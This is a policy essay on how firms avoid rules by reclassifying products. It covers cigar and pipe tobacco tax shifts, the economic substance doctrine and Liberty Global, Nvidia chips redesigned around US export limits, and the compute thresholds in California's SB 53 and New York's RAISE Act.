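| Before April 2009 | $1.83 | $10.36 | Small, by $8.53 |
| Since April 2009 | $50.33 | $26.38 | Large, by $23.95 |

Above a price of about $95 per thousand, the tax is still lower in the small category, so only makers of inexpensive cigars had a reason to switch. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), the agency's first report on the effects of the new rates, found that many small cigars already weighed close to 3 pounds per thousand. Manufacturers could therefore switch easily by packing the tobacco more tightly on the same machines. Some then changed the label from "small cigars" to "filtered cigars" or just "cigars", often keeping the same packaging.

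Between January 2009 and September 2011, monthly sales of small cigars fell from about 430 million to 60 million, and monthly sales of large cigars rose from 411 million to over 1 billion. The change lasted, with large cigars going from about half of the cigar market in the 2008 fiscal year to about 98% in 2024, according to GAO's latest report, *Tobacco Taxes* (2025).

### Pipe tobacco for cigarettes

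Makers of loose tobacco could often get a lower tax rate without changing the product. Before 2009, roll-your-own and pipe tobacco were both taxed at $1.10 a pound. Since then, the rate has been $24.78 for roll-your-own tobacco and $2.83 for pipe tobacco. The tax code distinguishes them by whether a product's "appearance, type, packaging, or labeling" makes it suitable for cigarettes or for a pipe, and likely to sell for that use. It does not mention physical properties such as moisture or the width of the cut.

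The three manufacturers that agreed to speak to GAO for the 2012 report had all switched to selling pipe tobacco to stay competitive. One had changed the cut but acknowledged that there was no real difference, and a representative of another knew of no difference except the tax. GAO also found a manufacturer that marked its pipe tobacco with the letters MRD or CML to tell customers that it resembled Marlboro Red or Camel Light. Annual sales of pipe tobacco rose from 3.2 million pounds in 2008 to 30.5 million in 2011. Industry representatives attributed most of the increase to people rolling cigarettes with it.

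The Treasury responded in June 2009 with a rule requiring pipe tobacco to carry the words "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appears and barring packaging that suggests another use. The rule made it clear to manufacturers how to get the lower rate. The Treasury then asked for comments on physical standards, but companies disagreed about which to use, and some pointed out that a customer could buy a wide cut and grind it finer at home. In 2025 GAO reported that Treasury officials still had trouble telling pipe tobacco from roll-your-own tobacco for tax purposes. Roll-your-own tobacco's share of the two products' combined sales had fallen from 78% to 5%.

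GAO estimated that the two shifts cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011. GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. These figures depend on what smokers would have bought if the cheaper products had not been available. They are more likely too low than too high, because the method leaves out cigarette smokers who moved to pipe tobacco or cheap large cigars.

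### Gregory v. Helvering

Courts had faced a similar problem with income tax long before, and their answer was to look at a transaction's substance as well as its legal form. The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 valuable shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. She took a longer route:

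1. On 18 September 1928 she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which left her holding the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them for about $133,000 and reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which would have left her with a much smaller tax bill.

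The law let shareholders receive new shares tax-free in a "reorganization". Its definition included a company's transfer of assets to another company that the same shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. Gregory's second step met this definition exactly, and the Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, ruled for her. An appeals court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal.

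The justices accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that Averill was a validly created company. The taxpayer's motive did not decide the case. They asked whether the transaction was "the thing which the statute intended", and concluded that a reorganization meant rearranging a business. Averill, which existed for six days, had no business and was created only to transfer shares from one owner to another.

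The Court was still interpreting the word "reorganization" and did not claim a power to override the tax code. That helps to explain why the Federal Reserve lost in *Dimension* half a century later. A nonbank bank that gave up commercial loans really did stop making them for as long as it operated, and that was enough to put it outside the definition of a bank.

### The American test since 2010

After *Gregory*, American courts developed the economic substance doctrine but disagreed about its requirements. Some upheld a transaction that had either a real economic effect or a real business purpose, while others required both. Congress settled this in 2010 by writing both requirements into the tax code. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) sets out the text. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully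 changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than income tax.

Congress added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction adequately. A company that wrongly avoided $10 million would owe a further $2 million or $4 million. For most tax mistakes, a taxpayer can escape a penalty by showing good faith and reasonable cause, such as careful advice from a lawyer, but Congress removed that defence for these transactions. The lower rate for disclosure gives companies a reason to report their own doubtful transactions, which partly offsets the advantage of self-classification.

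Congress did not define "relevant" and said only that courts should determine relevance as if the new section had never been enacted. The question mattered in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), decided by the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. The 2017 tax law gave American companies a deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries and imposed a new tax on those subsidiaries' profits, but the two provisions took effect at different times. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the telecommunications company Liberty Global planned a restructuring around that gap.

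Liberty Global called its plan Project Soy. The company changed a foreign subsidiary's corporate form and capital structure, then sold the subsidiary within the corporate group before the end of the tax year. According to Covington (2026), the early steps generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings on paper. Liberty Global claimed the dividend deduction on that basis, then sought a refund of about $110 million.

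Liberty Global agreed, for the purposes of the case, that the first three steps neither meaningfully changed its economic position nor had a substantial purpose apart from tax, as PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026) explains. It mainly argued that the economic substance doctrine was not relevant, because the steps were ordinary business transactions of a kind that courts do not usually question. The court rejected this argument by two votes to one in April 2026. According to Steptoe, it judged the plan as a whole, even though the doctrine would not have applied to some of the steps on their own. This approach is a strong answer to splitting, since the company could not avoid the doctrine by dividing one scheme into harmless pieces.

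The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer tries to obtain "a benefit not intended by Congress". Judge Allison Eid, who dissented, thought this left too much to courts and the government. In August the full court refused to rehear the case, with Eid and two other judges dissenting. Eid argued that Congress had made relevance a separate condition, which courts should decide by looking at where earlier judges had applied the doctrine, though she did not deny that Liberty Global had sought to exploit a loophole. The Tax Court, which hears most tax disputes, had taken the same approach to relevance in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). Sixteen years after Congress wrote the test into law, federal courts therefore disagree about when it applies.

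### Britain's general rule and its panel

Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. It covers arrangements that had a tax advantage as a main purpose, but applies only if nobody could reasonably regard them as a reasonable course of action. Under this test, which tax lawyers call "double reasonableness", an arrangement is safe if reasonable people could disagree about it, even if the judge would disapprove. Judges consider, among other things, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, whether the result fits the policy behind the law, and whether the plan was meant to exploit a gap in the law.

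Before the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can use the rule, it must refer the case to an independent advisory panel, whose members come mainly from tax practice and business. Three of them consider the arrangement and give an opinion. The opinion does not bind HMRC or the courts, but a court must take it into account, along with official guidance that the panel has approved. HMRC must also prove that the arrangement is abusive. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel sided with HMRC in a case where employees received their rewards in gold bullion to avoid tax. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose under the rule have faced a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage they sought.

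### Uncertainty, cost and notice

The main complaint about such rules is that companies cannot tell in advance when officials will use them. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), in a brief supporting Liberty Global, accused the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) of "regulation by litigation" because it had refused to issue guidelines. The IRS had said in 2010 that it did not intend to list transactions that the doctrine would or would not cover. Business groups told the court that its decision gave the IRS a blank cheque to challenge routine transactions that complied with the code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). One of them, a paper industry association, argued that penalties without a good-faith defence were unfair to companies that had relied on the code's express words, as Conventus Law reports.

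The uncertainty burdens even companies that never lose a case, because they pay for legal opinions and some give up legitimate transactions. It also burdens the tax authority, which has to prove what a scheme was for. In Britain, HMRC must also refer the case to the panel before it can act.

Liberty Global is a poor example of unfair surprise, because the company conceded that three steps of its plan had no substantial purpose apart from tax. Even if it could reasonably doubt that the test applied, it had plenty of warning about how the test would come out. Federal Tax Procedure Blog also argues that judges used the doctrine long before 2010 and could still use it if the statutory version did not apply. There is also a reason not to publish exact limits, since, as Kaplow's example of the listed chemicals suggests, a planner who knows precisely which schemes the authorities will challenge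 can design one that falls just outside.

These replies are convincing for elaborate schemes, but less so for an ordinary company restructuring, where tax is nearly always one consideration among several. The Tenth Circuit's test also depends on what Congress intended, which is often the question in dispute. The British rule handles these problems better because it covers only cases that no reasonable person would defend, and HMRC must consult outsiders before using it. Some abusive schemes will probably escape as a result, but that seems acceptable when the penalties are so high.

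### Why substance did not catch the cigars

None of this helped the Treasury with tobacco. Congress limited the 2010 test to benefits under the income tax, and the tobacco tax is an excise, a tax on particular goods. Britain's general rule does not cover excise duties either. The older reasoning from *Gregory* would very likely have failed too. The Supreme Court could read a business purpose into the idea of a reorganization, but a threshold of "more than 3 pounds per thousand" contains no similar idea. A cigar that weighs enough is a large cigar in substance as well as in form, and real customers smoke it. Treasury officials told GAO that they had no authority to recover revenue lost through such "legitimate modifications". The anti-evasion clauses in export law have the same problem when a seller offers a product that really does fall below the limit.

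The Treasury had a better argument about the relabelled pipe tobacco, because manufacturers had barely changed it and customers were plainly buying it to make cigarettes. Based on GAO's evidence, much of it seems to have met the definition of roll-your-own tobacco. But it could also meet the definition of pipe tobacco, which depended partly on the label, and the manufacturer wrote the label.

The tax on a large cigar depends on the manufacturer's price, so some companies sell their cigars cheaply to a middleman and pay tax on that price. If the sale was not a genuine bargain between unrelated parties, the Treasury can charge tax on a fair market price instead. GAO reported in 2025 that seven completed investigations since 2019 had produced only $1.1 million in extra tax. Even when officials can tax a transaction by its substance rather than its form, enforcing the rule one company at a time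 may recover very little.

### Removing the gain

The most effective remedy is probably to remove the incentive to reclassify. The definitions of pipe and roll-your-own tobacco were just as vague before 2009, but both products were taxed at the same rate, and officials told GAO that there had been no revenue reason to clarify the difference. When the rates diverged and the definitions stayed the same, sales moved to the lower-taxed product within months.

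For pipe tobacco, this would mean applying the roll-your-own rate, which GAO estimated would raise an extra $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion over five years. For large cigars, Congress could set a minimum tax equal to the small cigar rate, about 5 cents each. The minimum would not affect expensive handmade cigars, which are already taxed far more, but it would remove the tax benefit of adding weight to cheap ones. GAO estimated that the minimum would raise an extra $374 million to $510 million over five years, but this estimate is less certain because GAO had to assume an average retail price.

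GAO suggested in 2012 that Congress consider equalising the rates, but Congress had not done so by February 2026, according to GAO's record of the recommendation. The *End Tobacco Loopholes Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would tax all tobacco products at equivalent rates and double the rate for roll-your-own tobacco. Combining equal rates with a large tax increase gives more people a reason to oppose the bill.

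Lawmakers regulating AI cannot copy this remedy completely, because they want to put heavier duties on some models than on others. They could still make the duties increase gradually, so that a developer would gain little by keeping a model just below a threshold. Equal treatment also works only among the products a law covers. For example, the federal tobacco tax does not apply to e-cigarettes or nicotine pouches, and sales of both have grown quickly. In 2022 Congress widened the definition of a tobacco product in food and drug law to include nicotine from any source, but it did not change the definition in the tax code.

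## Export limits on AI chips: products redesigned around a number, and the rules rewritten

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, has avoided export limits by making its chips less capable, much as cigar makers avoided a tax by making their product heavier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the limits. BIS can rewrite its rules without waiting for Congress, so it has fixed them more often than Congress fixed the banking or tobacco laws, though not always quickly.

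### The 2022 limits and the chips that followed

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that companies would need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China from 21 October, and that it would presume most applications should be denied. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using such chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. The first was 4,800 for computing performance, which BIS measured by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processed. The second was for the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips, not counting its memory. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models,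 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s. BIS had evidently set both limits with the A100 in mind.

Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting.

Nvidia had some warning of where the limits would fall. BIS had sent Nvidia and AMD notices restricting exports in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia told investors that its notice also covered future chips that roughly matched the A100 in both performance and link speed. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. It later made the H800, a Chinese version of its next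 chip, the H100, with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Both Chinese versions kept the full computing performance of the originals.

Nvidia escaped the two-part definition as the nonbank banks had escaped theirs, by giving up the part that was easier to lose. That was link speed, because engineers can write software that sends less data between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, setting aside part of each chip's processing power to manage the traffic. A year after setting the limits, BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

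### The 2023 formulas

The new rule, which BIS announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed test. It kept a measure of computing performance, with a clearer definition because companies had complained that there were several ways to count operations. It also added a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

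MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula has a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The area includes only silicon made with relatively modern transistors.

The H100 performs about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. A data-centre chip fell into the most restricted group if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100 met both tests, and the A800 and H800 also fell into this group.

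BIS created a second group for weaker chips, which a company could sell to China if it gave the agency 25 days' notice and BIS did not object. The group covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Within weeks, reports described three new Nvidia chips for China. All three fell just outside the second group. The main one, the H20, performs 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. It has the same area as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9.

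| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Why it escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | It did not |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP below 1,600 |

BIS wanted the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into quarters, each piece would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit of 4,800, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have been 19.4. Cutting it into tenths would have avoided the licence requirement, since each piece would have had a TPP of 1,583, but a buyer would have had to connect ten times as many chips. The test also made redesign more expensive, because to keep the H20's density low, Nvidia had to use a very large piece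 of silicon for a small amount of computing.

BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they were "not designed or marketed" for data centres, mainly to spare gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,285, so it was not exempt. In December 2023 Nvidia released a version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Sellers have some control over the classification because it depends partly on how they market a chip, as it depends on the label for pipe tobacco, but a gaming chip above 4,800 did not qualify for the exemption however it was marketed.

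### Memory and the H20

Neither formula measured memory. To run a trained language model, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it produces. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H100, which reads 3,350 GB/s, can read them about 48 times a second, and the H20, which reads 4,000 GB/s, can read them about 57 times. When a chip handles many users' requests together, one reading serves them all and computing performance matters more. The H20 could still beat the H100 at some of the work of running models, despite having only 15% of its computing performance.

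In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day". The H20 was already public knowledge, but BIS did not restrict it until 16 months after her warning, under the next administration.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of them. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and AMD warned of up to $800 million in charges for its own chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia then reportedly prepared another chip, the RTX 6000D, with a memory speed of 1,398 GB/s, just under the reported new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

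### Whether redesign defeated the rules

BIS's own account is the best evidence that the A800 and H800 defeated the first rule. The rule was meant to deny China chips for training advanced models, and Nvidia's redesigned chips could train them nearly as well as the restricted ones.

The H20 is a harder case. People who think the 2023 rule worked can point out that a limit is supposed to permit whatever falls below it. BIS had described the original controls as "calibrated" to avoid undue interference with trade, and Raimondo said, days after her warning, that Nvidia could and should sell China AI chips for commercial use. Chinese buyers also gave up much more than smokers who bought the heavier cigars. A company training a model on H20s would have needed six or seven times as many chips to match the H100's computing performance, plus the extra power and networking.

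Critics argue that BIS was worried about China's "development and deployment" of AI models, and that the H20 was very good for deployment. The distinction between training and running a model has also weakened, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts for scoring. The formulas also limited each chip but not how many China could buy. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024, which together would match the computing performance of about 150,000 H100s.

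The 2023 rule seems to have achieved much of its purpose. It made Chinese companies pay more for training capacity, but it left a gap for chips used to run models, which BIS took about a year and a half to address.

### Permission to sell again

The restriction on the H20 lasted three months in practice. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Some lawyers doubted this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

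BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,830, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. BIS had again drawn limits around particular products, but this time to let them through. The H200 is better than the H800 that BIS restricted in 2023, so the change was a decision to let China have more powerful chips, not a response to a redesign. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the technology policy think tank IST, says that the reopening of H200 sales and Congress's interest in restricting cloud access sent "mixed signals".

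The conditions in the January rule protect against redesign better than either formula does. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero. An applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. The seller still classifies its product first, but an independent American laboratory must check the figures by testing samples before export.

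### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres outside China could therefore buy restricted chips and rent them to Chinese companies. According to *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider.

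BIS wrote in October 2023 that it was concerned about Chinese companies using data centres abroad, and asked cloud providers for comments. The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. This left exporters unsure which older requirements survived, and in May 2026 BIS (2026) had to confirm that a company headquartered in China still needed a licence for chips it bought elsewhere, though not for chips it only rented.

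Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP above 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California and New York. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about 36 million even if they were only as powerful as H100s.

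BIS attached a condition to the sale of the chip, which it clearly has power to control, instead of declaring that renting a chip is an export. It thereby largely avoided the risk that the Federal Reserve took in *Dimension*, where the Fed lost because it tried to expand a definition that Congress had written. BIS may face more difficulty over older contracts. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's assertions about the legal status of past arrangements "contestable".

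The drafters anticipated several kinds of reclassification. The rules count linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings on the same network. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit, though training one model across them would be difficult. The rules also exempt "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The same chips can train a language model, so preventing misuse of the exemption will depend on how well operators can check what their customers are doing.

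A customer who rents chips keeps the model it has trained after access ends. This weakens the argument supporters of the old position can make, that renting is safer than selling because the operator can see who the customer is and cut off access. Industry groups and foreign governments have objected to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House has passed it but the Senate has not. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, supports the bill but calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

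### Smuggling

Some restricted chips reach China through false paperwork or resale in a third country. In these cases the seller or middleman is breaking the law, so no definition needs fixing. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, equivalent to on the order of a million H100s with their servers and cooling. If that is even roughly right, smuggling may have weakened the controls more than any redesign has.

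The remedies are inspections, prosecutions and licences for exports to likely transit countries. The November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. House Democrats are also seeking records about a Singapore investigation into whether chips were diverted, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

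### How well the regulators' tools worked

Using several measures worked better from 2023, when a chip no longer had to reach every limit to need a licence. High performance alone was enough, and the density limit caught smaller chips that fell below the performance limit. Nvidia still found a feature that the rules did not measure.

Regular review was meant to deal with this. Press reports in October 2023 suggested that BIS would update the rules at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, and an expert at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote that the controls would have to remain "a moving target" (CNAS (2023)). The actual repairs took longer each time:

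| Way around the rule | When it was public | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links (A800) | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Fast memory, less computing (H20) | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| Renting abroad | October 2023 at the latest | November 2026 | 37 months |

BIS can change a limit overnight because export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, so procedure does not explain these delays. BIS also has to judge how much trade to give up, and the answer changed with the administration. Still, the first two repairs were faster than Congress's response to nonbank banks, which took seven years, and Congress has not changed tobacco tax rates since 2009.

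The fastest tool is a letter from BIS telling a company that a product needs a licence, which takes effect at once. After announcing the 2023 rule, the government told Nvidia to apply the new limits to its data-centre chips immediately, while other sellers had 30 days. Letters can also describe a product in looser terms than a published rule, as the H20 letter did. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know what it contains. It can also help the recipient with its next redesign, since the August 2022 letter gave Nvidia an early idea of the limits that the A800 would have to avoid.

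Export law also forbids any transaction made "with intent to evade" the rules. The clause is useful against a middleman who invents a customer in Singapore but does little against a chip like the H20. Nvidia openly designed the H20 to comply, and selling a product that needs no licence is not evasion merely because the seller wanted to avoid needing one. A broader clause might treat any chip designed for a restricted market as over the limit, but then companies could no longer rely on the limit to know what they could sell.

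BIS took a different approach to chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. The factory often had to rely on the designer's word that a chip was below the limits. In 2024, a part that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another Chinese customer turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules barred TSMC from supplying. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is specific evidence that it is not.

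One accepted way to rebut the presumption is to show that a chip has a low transistor count, which a chip packager can check without trusting the designer. For some chips without high-speed memory, the permitted count rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Because the rule already includes these increases, BIS does not have to reopen it each time ordinary chips improve. The November 2026 rule kept the presumption and gave designers in restricted countries fewer ways to rebut it.

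## California and New York: what counts as a "frontier model" and as deployment

Only legislatures can change the compute thresholds in California's and New York's statutes, whereas BIS can change an export limit overnight. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. New York first adopted its own definitions, but in March 2026 it replaced them with California's, almost word for word. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

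Both laws mainly require disclosure. A developer that meets both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys, and send the state reports of certain serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a much shorter report on each model. Only developers that meet both thresholds face the civil penalties, which in California are at most $1 million per violation.

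### The definitions in SB 53

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, starts with the term "foundation model", which it defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model has to meet all three requirements, so a system that only designs proteins is outside the law however much compute its developer used. Makers of general chatbots are unlikely to escape the law this way, since they would have to give up the generality that their customers pay for.

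A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The definition covers both kinds of arithmetic, so a developer cannot avoid it by switching from one to the other. The total must include compute from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". This prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by splitting one model's training into stages that each stay below the threshold.

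A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or "intends to use", enough compute to pass the threshold. The intent clause brings a developer under the law when training starts, months before the total reaches 10^26. Intent is easier to prove here than in most areas of law, because a developer has to budget for a large run and reserve the chips in advance. But a developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 and later decides to continue becomes a frontier developer only when it changes its plan.

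A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, so a large company cannot escape the test by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But an investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. A start-up could raise that much from such investors and train a frontier model years before it earned $500 million a year.

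| Clause | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integer or floating-point operations | Changing the type of arithmetic | Reaching similar ability with fewer operations |
| Original run plus later training | Splitting one model's training into stages | Dividing the work among several models or companies |
| "Intends to use" | Avoiding the duties until training ends | A change of plan during training |
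| Revenue of affiliates | Placing the model in a small subsidiary | A start-up with rich investors and little revenue |

SB 53 has no general anti-avoidance rule. It requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which could decide a close case about an unclear phrase. But that requirement would probably not extend the law to a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, for the same reason that the Federal Reserve could not regulate nonbank banks as banks.

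### Later training that crosses the threshold

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with one trillion weights on 11.7 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training takes about 7 × 10^25 operations. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning and releases the model. Six months later it does another round of reinforcement learning and releases an updated version.

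| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Second round | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

No single stage comes near 10^26, but the updated version is a frontier model. The law firm Cooley makes the same point about New York's identical clause in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The developer must publish a report when it releases the update and have a framework that covers the model. If the developer planned the second round from the beginning, it was a frontier developer from the first day of training.

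The law counts compute per model, not per developer. If the developer had applied the second round to a separate copy of the original model, it would have had one model at 9 × 10^25 and another at 8.5 × 10^25. It would have done the same total training without producing a frontier model, even if it sold both models as a single service. Each model would lack the other's extra training, but that could matter little if the two did different jobs.

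The definition also leaves some doubt about which computation counts toward the total. During reinforcement learning, generating the attempts to be scored can take more computation than adjusting the weights. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include both. A developer that counted only the weight adjustments would reach a lower figure, and the state has no routine way to check the count.

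### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The harder question is whose compute counts when one company trains a model and another modifies it. Suppose a developer uses 9.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes the weights. A travel company with $10 billion in revenue downloads the model and fine-tunes it for customer service with 3 × 10^24 operations. If both companies' compute counts, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the travel company has produced a frontier model, although it did only about 3% of the training. If only the travel company's own compute counts, its total is far below the threshold.

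Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to count the compute of everyone who trained a model. That reading fits the definition of a frontier model, which requires the total to include the original training run. It fits the definition of a frontier developer less well. That definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, and a company that downloads a finished model did not use the compute that trained it. But the same sentence measures the amount by the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run, so neither this reading nor one that counts only the company's own compute is clearly wrong.

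Both readings have bad results. If the compute used to train the base model counts, the law could cover companies whose business is not developing AI. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively and has more than enough revenue. It might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service. If only a company's own compute counts, a firm whose main business is AI could build a product close to the frontier on an open-weight model and have no obligations to the state. Curl names the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI as firms that could do this.

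The narrow reading would also let companies split the work. If one company did 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated partner did another 5 × 10^25 on the same model, the model would pass the threshold, but neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. New York's version deals with this better because the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two partners could count as one developer. SB 53 does not define "person".

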